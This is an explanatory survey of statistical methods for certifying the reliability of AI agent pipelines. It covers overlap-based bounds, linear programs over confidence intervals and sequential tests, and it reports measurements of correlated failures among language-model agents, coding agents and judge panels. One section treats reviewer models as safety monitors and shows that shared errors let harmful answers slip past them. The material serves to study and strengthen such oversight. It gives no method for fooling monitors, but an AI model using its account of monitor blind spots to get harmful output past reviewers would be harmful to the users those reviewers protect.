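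The limit is hard to compute because it is a minimum over all combinations of component reliabilities, and a search that stops too soon returns a value that is too high. In the example, a search might stop at a reliability of 0.85 for both components and return 0.7225. If the true values are 0.8 and 0.9, the system reliability is 0.72, and both components pass all their tests 11.3 percent of the time. The supposed 90 percent limit would then hold at most 88.7 percent of the time.

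Zhaohui Li avoids this by dividing the space of possible reliabilities into boxes and discarding a box only after proving that it can't contain a lower minimum. Whenever the computation stops, the lowest value still possible in the remaining boxes is a valid bound. The preprint tests the method only on one- and two-component systems, so it doesn't show whether the computation would be practical for 20 criteria with mixed passes and failures.

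### What it takes to prove an overlap

Two other preprints, both from August 2026 and neither peer-reviewed, certify bounds that use overlaps between failures. Zhenpeng Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, turns Hunter's tree bound into a certificate for systems that work in stages. If Uᵢ is an upper limit on the failure probability of stage i and Lᵢⱼ a lower limit on the probability that stages i and j both fail, then

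P(F) ≤ Σᵢ Uᵢ − Σ Lᵢⱼ,

where the second sum runs over the links of a spanning tree. The analyst can choose the tree with the largest sum after seeing the data. As long as all the limits hold, every tree gives a valid bound, including the chosen one.

Overlaps are rarer than individual failures, so estimating them takes more runs. The Clopper–Pearson lower limit on an overlap is zero until both failures have occurred in the same run. If the overlap has probability q, seeing it at least once with 95 percent probability takes about 3/q runs. That is about 15,000 runs for criteria A and B in the data set, and 150,000 for A and D.

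A better statistical method can't remove the need for so many runs. If two stages never fail together, no sample contains a joint failure, and a valid method may claim an overlap in at most 5 percent of such samples. But a sample with no joint failures is also likely when the overlap is real and n is well below 1/q. Zhenpeng Li proves that any method with these error rates needs at least about 2.3/q runs.

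To show that the failure probability is below a target α when the true value is α − γ, the analyst needs on the order of α(1 − α)/γ² test runs. If the failure probability is only just below the target, the available runs may therefore be too few to certify it, even if the analyst has proven that an overlap exists.

### A two-stage test on network traffic

Zhenpeng Li tests the certificate on language models that detect network attacks. The first stage assigns traffic to one of five categories, and the second identifies the variant of the attack. Each stage returns a set of possible labels and fails if the correct one is missing. Conformal prediction, a method that sets the cutoff for these sets from labeled examples, keeps each stage's average failure rate at or below 5 percent. The union bound then limits the average failure rate of the whole pipeline to 10 percent.

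That 10 percent is an average over all the sets of examples that could have determined the cutoffs. A particular pipeline can exceed it, so a separate audit is useful. In the main test of six models on two data sets, one of the 12 combinations failed in 10.6 percent of cases.

Directly counting pipeline failures gave a lower average upper limit than the nominal 10 percent only in the larger audit. With 397 runs for one data set and 109 for the other, the limit averaged 12.4 percent. With 3,500 and 1,376 runs, it fell to 8.6 percent, which is 13.7 percent below the nominal value. The certificate built from separate limits improved on the nominal value by only 0.6 percent. Its two upper limits added up to 10.6 percent, and subtracting the proven overlap of 0.7 percentage points brought it to 9.9 percent.

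These percentages understate the benefit of the audit because they are measured against the nominal 10 percent, which is not a certified limit for a particular pipeline. Compared with the certified sum of 10.6 percent, direct counting lowers the limit by about 19 percent and the proven overlap lowers it by about 6.5 percent. The averages also combine two data sets with very different results. Direct counting gave a limit below 10 percent for all six models on the data set where the stages often failed together, but for only one model on the other, where joint failures occurred in 0.1 to 0.5 percent of runs.

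With only two stages, the certificate built from separate limits has little practical use. Measuring the overlap requires running both stages on the same inputs, and anyone who has those runs can count the pipeline failures directly, as Zhenpeng Li recommends. The certificate becomes useful with three or more stages, when an auditor can test some pairs together but not the whole chain. The preprint includes no test of this case.

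An overlap can also be an artifact of how the stages are defined. In an earlier version of the experiment, the second stage's label was another name for the first stage's category. The correlation between the failures averaged 0.78 in that version and 0.30 after Zhenpeng Li gave the second stage its own task.

### A linear program over confidence intervals

The linear program for exact data treats each known probability as an equation. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) replaces each equation with a Clopper–Pearson interval, and the intervals together form a box of possible probabilities. The program then finds the lowest success probability that any point in the box allows. If every interval contains its true probability, the true system is among those the program considers, so the result can't be higher than the system's true success probability.

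They apply this to four AI agents, all running the same language model, on 717 retail and finance tasks. Fixed code, not another model, decides whether each agent passed. All four agents passed in 53.3 percent of the tasks. The table shows what the program says about this probability:

| Information used | Range if the rates were exact | Certified lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Singles and pairs | 0.508–0.557 | 0.2455 |
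| Singles, pairs and triples | 0.527–0.534 | 0.4116 |

Adding triples raises the lower end of the exact range by only 0.02 but raises the certified limit by 0.17, so most of the gain comes from sampling error. For example, the probability that all four agents pass is at least

P(1,2) + P(1,3) + P(1,4) − 2P(1),

where P(1,2) is the probability that agents 1 and 2 both pass. This adds up the errors of three pairs and twice the error of a single probability. With 717 tasks, each error can be about 0.05, which is enough to reduce a limit of 0.51 to about 0.26. Triples allow the bound P(1,2,3) + P(1,2,4) − P(1,2), which contains only three errors.

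Adding information can weaken the certificate, because each extra interval takes a share of the error budget and widens the others. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest dividing the budget among all 14 intervals from the start, even if the program uses only ten. The limit from singles and pairs then drops from 0.2455 to 0.2357, but adding triples can no longer make it worse.

Here too, counting joint successes directly gives a better bound than the linear program. All four agents worked on the same tasks, and 382 joint successes in 717 tasks give a 95 percent lower limit of about 0.50. The linear program is meant for cases where no one has run the complete system. Software can't tell from a table of passes and failures whether the columns come from the same runs, so Bhardwaj and colleagues make the linear program the default in theirs and count joint successes only after the user confirms that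 the whole system ran together.

Both preprints deal with frequent failures. The traffic pipelines failed in about 4 to 11 percent of cases, and in almost half of the tasks at least one of the four agents failed. For an overlap with a probability of one in 100,000, the 3/q rule requires 300,000 shared runs to be reasonably sure of seeing it even once.

### When more data makes a certificate worse

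An analyst could instead fit a model of the dependence between failures and use it to calculate the missing joint probabilities. A common choice is the normal model with one shared variable that underlies Dunnett and Sobel's formula. This structure can follow from the limit-state functions in the first-order method, but it is only an assumption when the model is fitted to counts of passes and failures.

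Bhardwaj and colleagues construct a case in which the assumption fails but no test that uses only single components and pairs can detect the failure. Three components each succeed with probability 0.6, and any two succeed together with probability 0.465. The normal model then implies that all three succeed with probability 0.392. But a system with the same single and pair probabilities, in which no component ever succeeds alone, has a joint success probability of only 0.330.

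They draw samples from this second system, fit the normal model to each, and calculate a 95 percent lower limit by bootstrap, which means refitting the model to many random resamples of the data. The limit should be at or below the true value in at least 95 percent of the samples:

| Runs per sample | Normal model wrong | Normal model right |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 36% | 95% |
| 500 | 7% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 96% |
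| 2,000 | 1% | 94% |

The normal model overestimates the joint success probability by 0.062 however many runs there are, while the margin that the bootstrap subtracts shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Once that margin is much smaller than 0.062, the bootstrap's lower limit almost always lies above the true value. The bootstrap correctly measures the uncertainty in the fitted model's estimate but doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong. The linear program's limit was valid in all 1,600 samples, including those for which the normal model was right.

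### Stopping early and changing conditions

The Clopper–Pearson limit assumes that the analyst fixes the number of runs in advance. Suppose a team plans to certify a system with 3,000 failure-free runs, sees one failure, and adds 1,700 runs to meet the requirement for one failure. Because the system gets a second chance to pass, one with a failure probability of exactly 0.001 now passes 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5.

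Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a test that lets a team check the result after every run. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the system fails too often. For a target failure probability of 0.001, a team could start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.0005 after each success and by 0.5005 after each failure, and certify the system when the score reaches 20. If the failure probability is always at least 0.001, the score doesn't rise on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5 percent. Certification takes about 6,000 runs if none fail, twice as many as the fixed plan, and each failure adds about 1,400 runs. In simulations with a required success rate of 80 percent, the test certified at most 4.7 percent of systems with exactly that rate.

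Runs must also be independent for the other limits to hold. Runs that tend to fail in clusters provide less information than the same number of independent runs. If the 717 agent tasks are treated as only 478 independent ones, the certified limit falls from 0.4116 to 0.3847. This is a larger reduction in the number of tasks than the measured clustering justifies.

A certificate can fail when the inputs change, no matter how many test runs support it. Zhenpeng Li took first-stage classifiers calibrated on one data set and ran them on traffic from the other. In all 12 tests, none of the 2,000 label sets contained the correct label, although one model's top guess was right 78 percent of the time. Almost all the sets were empty, which an operator could have noticed without knowing the correct labels.

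## Learned components that back each other up

Developers often add a second model to catch the first one's mistakes. A reviewer may check each answer before the user sees it, or several models may vote on whether an action is safe. With one reviewer, harm occurs only if the first model makes a harmful mistake and the reviewer misses it, so the two models form a parallel system. The usual argument for such a backup relies on multiplying the two failure rates, which is correct only if the models fail independently. In that case, two models that each fail in 1 percent of runs would both fail in 0.01 percent of runs.

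### Opposite effects on a union and an intersection

Assign each failure event a variable that is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The covariance of two such variables is the pair probability minus the product of the single failure probabilities, so

P(F₁ ∩ F₂) = p₁p₂ + Cov(F₁, F₂)

P(F₁ ∪ F₂) = p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂ − Cov(F₁, F₂).

A positive covariance raises the probability that both events occur, and lowers the probability that at least one occurs, by the same amount. If each component fails as often as before but the components fail together in more runs, fewer runs contain any failure.

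Zhenpeng Li gives an example with two stages that each fail in 5 percent of cases, with a correlation of 0.298 between the failures. If the failures were independent, at least one stage would fail in 9.75 percent of cases and both would fail in 0.25 percent. With the correlation, these probabilities are 8.33 and 1.67 percent. The correlation therefore modestly reduces the risk of system failure if the stages form a series system, but increases it nearly sevenfold if one stage is supposed to back up the other.

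### Two agents on 18,000 missions

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often two AI agents fail together and varied how much the agents had in common. As in their test of four agents, the tasks came from retail and finance, and fixed code scored the results. Here the first agent handed its work to the second. The first agent always ran the model Mistral Small 24B. The second ran the same model, the smaller Ministral 8B from the same vendor, or Gemma 3 12B from a different vendor. Each combination completed 6,000 missions:

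| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both fail if independent | Both fail, as a share of missions with any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% |
| Same vendor, different model | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% |
| Different vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.4% |

Ministral fails more often than Gemma and so has more failures of its own, which lowers its percentage in the last column and makes the model from the same vendor look like the better choice. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also compare odds ratios, which divide the odds that the second agent fails when the first fails by the odds that it fails when the first succeeds. The odds ratio is about 780 for two copies of the same model, 131 with Ministral and 107 with Gemma. Using a different model clearly weakens the association, but the difference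 between Ministral and Gemma is within sampling error. Bhardwaj and colleagues had expected a different vendor to weaken the association further, and report that this prediction failed.

The best backup is the model that most often succeeds when the first agent fails, which the odds ratio doesn't measure. A second copy of the same model succeeded in 8.0 percent of the first agent's failures, Gemma in 12.7 percent and Ministral in 2.8 percent. Ministral would have been the worst backup of the three because it failed so often, even though its failures were less strongly associated with the first agent's than a copy's were.

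These figures come from a handoff in which both agents had to succeed, not from a backup. A bad result from the first agent could also have caused the second to fail. In a smaller test, three agents received each mission separately and couldn't see each other's work. Two copies of Mistral Small still failed together in 83 to 85 percent of the missions in which at least one of them failed, so handoffs can't explain all of the dependence.

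The experiment tested only one alternative model from the same vendor and one from a different vendor, and the models differed in ability as well as in training. Bhardwaj and colleagues also chose the odds ratio as their main measure after seeing the data. Still, two copies of the same model had the strongest association on all five measures they report.

All three models failed far more often than a safety-critical component should. In a further test with Grok 4.5 as the first agent, the first agent failed in 33 of 1,901 missions, and the second failed in all 33. If the agents failed independently, we would expect about two joint failures. The actual number was 17 times as high, compared with 2.5 times for the two copies of Mistral Small, so multiplying the probabilities can underestimate joint failures by a much larger factor when failures are rare. This test was again a handoff, so some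 of the second agent's failures may have resulted from the first's.

### Independently written programs

Software engineers had the same hope for redundancy in the 1970s. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, and the programs vote on each output. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the best-known test of this idea, published by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in 1986. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later analysis traced most of the joint failures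 to a few kinds of mistakes, mainly in geometric calculations.

In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee had published a model that explains why programmers who work separately can still produce programs that fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two independently chosen programs both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

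P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the value for independent failures, and the variance is positive unless every input is equally hard. Suppose that on each of 2 percent of the inputs, half of all programs fail, and that no program fails on the rest. A randomly chosen program then fails on 1 percent of inputs on average, but two randomly chosen programs both fail on 0.5 percent, 50 times as often as if they failed independently.

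If the two programs come from different development methods, each method has its own difficulty function, and the covariance of the two functions replaces the variance. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, this covariance is negative, and the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Ron and colleagues credit Littlewood and Miller with arguing that varying the development method may improve reliability.

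Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents. They used 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the initial 200 tests. At least two programs failed together in 429 of the million further tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and changing the model or programming language does not remove the ambiguity.

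Voting still helped. A single program failed an average of 387 tests, while a majority vote among three programs failed an average of 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 had no failures. The other groups averaged about 416 failures each, slightly more than a single program. The benefit apparently depended on whether two of the three programs shared a mistake, which a developer choosing a group in advance wouldn't know.

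### Shared difficulty and shared weights

Copies of one language model may fail together because they have the same weights or because some inputs are hard for any model. Zhenpeng Li tested these two explanations with the two-stage network-traffic classifiers. On one data set, sharing a model added almost nothing to the dependence between the two stages' failures. The correlation was 0.513 when the same model performed both stages and 0.509 when different models did. It fell to 0.006 when Li shuffled the inputs so that the two stages received different ones. On the other data set, the correlation was close to zero in all three cases.

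Li attributes the dependence to shared difficulty. However, all six models were fine-tuned on the same labeled examples, so "difficulty" here includes anything the models failed to learn from those examples.

The same comparison gives a rough estimate for the agents of Bhardwaj and colleagues. The covariance of the two agents' failures was 0.216 for two copies of Mistral Small and 0.191 when the second agent used Gemma, so about 88 percent remained after the change of model. Some of the remaining covariance may come from the handoff rather than from hard missions.

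*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) finds a much smaller role for difficulty. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. Their majority vote was far less accurate than a vote of independent judges would have been, and differences in difficulty explained only 6.8 percent of this shortfall, or 13.5 percent with finer difficulty groups. Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about each pair. This can miss pairs that are easy for people but hard for models, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict Li's.

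Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Agreement was higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models, so better models may not make more independent reviewers. These percentages don't measure how often two models are wrong together, but they suggest that a reviewer may miss an error because it would have given the same wrong answer. In the same study, a model used to grade others overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

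Forecasting errors can also be correlated across models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

### Votes among several models

Torrado (2026), in *Quantifying Dependence Effects on k-out-of-n Reliability Relative to the Independent Benchmark*, studies systems that work as long as at least k of their n components work. A series system requires all n, a parallel system requires one, and a majority vote among three requires two. If the components fail independently, each with probability p, the system works with probability

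Σⱼ C(n, j)(1 − p)ʲpⁿ⁻ʲ, with j running from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j components out of n.

Suppose three reviewers each miss 1 percent of harmful answers. The table compares independent misses with the hard-input example above, in which each reviewer misses half of the hardest 2 percent and catches everything else:

| A harmful answer gets through if | Independent misses, per million | Misses only on hard answers, per million |
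|---|---|---|
| The only reviewer misses it | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| At least two of three miss it | 298 | 10,000 |
| All three miss it | 1 | 2,500 |

In the hard-input example, a majority vote is no better than a single reviewer because it is wrong on the hard answers just as often. If each reviewer missed three quarters of a smaller set of hard answers, keeping the overall miss rate at 1 percent, the vote would let through 11,250 per million, and adding more reviewers would raise that number. If each missed a fifth of a larger set, with the same overall rate, the vote would let through 5,200 per million.

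Blocking an answer when any one reviewer objects reduces misses to 2,500 per million, but it also means that a single false alarm blocks a harmless answer. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 2 percent of harmless answers, the system could block up to 6 percent of them. The system's false alarms are the union of the reviewers' false alarms, so positive dependence between reviewers' false alarms reduces the share of harmless answers blocked.

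Pair probabilities are not enough to determine how often a majority vote fails. For three components,

P(at least two fail) = p₁₂ + p₁₃ + p₂₃ − 2p₁₂₃,

where p₁₂₃ is the probability that all three fail. Li constructs two systems in which each component fails with probability 0.5 and each pair fails together with probability 0.27, slightly more often than independence implies. All three fail together with probability 0.04 in one system and 0.27 in the other. The formula gives a majority failure probability of 0.73 for the first system and 0.27 for the second, compared with 0.5 for independent components. With the pair probabilities fixed, more triple failures make the majority vote safer, because they concentrate the joint failures in fewer runs. Torrado likewise shows that dependence among larger groups can change a system's reliability even if the joint distribution of every pair stays the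 same.

The formula also shows that a vote among three copies of Mistral Small might help little. Each copy fails in about 39 percent of missions, so a majority would fail in 34 percent if the copies were independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate about 37 percent under one possible form of dependence. If each pair fails together in 35 percent of missions, as the measured overlap of 83 percent implies, a majority fails in 35 to 43 percent, depending on how often all three fail. Above 39 percent, the vote would be worse than a single copy.

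Kohli's panel of nine judges shows the same problem in practice. On 1,000 sentence pairs, the majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge and about 94 percent predicted for independent judges. On two other data sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9 percent of the time. Answers were scored against the majority view of human annotators, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements.

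Kohli summarizes the dependence as an effective number of judges,

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an effective number of 3.51 for a panel of ten judges, and finds that changing the model family, the style of the prompt or the training seed does not eliminate the shared errors.

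The effective number describes how much the average vote varies, and can't be used to calculate the probability that every judge fails. At the average error rate in Kohli's test, two independent judges would both be wrong on about 10 percent of the sentence pairs, and nine would all be wrong on fewer than one pair in 10,000. The nine judges in the test were all wrong on 5.1 percent of the pairs.

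### How much credit a backup can get

Without the independence assumption, adding a reviewer model does little to lower the upper bound on harm if the two models haven't been tested together. If the first model fails in 0.1 percent of runs and the reviewer misses 1 percent of harmful answers on some other test, the bound is still 0.1 percent, because the reviewer might miss every mistake the first model makes. Adding more reviewers doesn't lower this bound unless someone tests them together with the first model or with each other on the same cases.

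If harm requires every component to fail, its probability can't exceed the smallest probability that any two components fail together. For a majority vote among three, the upper bound is the sum of the three pair probabilities, since at least one pair must fail together. Also measuring how often all three fail gives the exact probability of harm. For larger groups, the linear program over confidence intervals can calculate a bound for any voting rule.

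A pair probability has to come from runs that represent actual use. To certify with 95 percent confidence that a model and its reviewer both fail in at most 10 runs per million, a developer needs about 300,000 runs without a joint failure. The reviewer doesn't have to check them all, because a joint failure can only occur when the model fails. If the model fails in one run in 1,000, the reviewer has about 300 mistakes to check and must catch every one. But the developer still needs a reliable way to find those mistakes among the 300,000 runs.

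Testing the reviewer requires the first model's own mistakes, because examples written for the test may be easier to catch. Upgrading either model also means measuring the pair probability again. An upgrade that halves the first model's failure rate may leave harm as likely as before, if it eliminates only mistakes that the reviewer would have caught.
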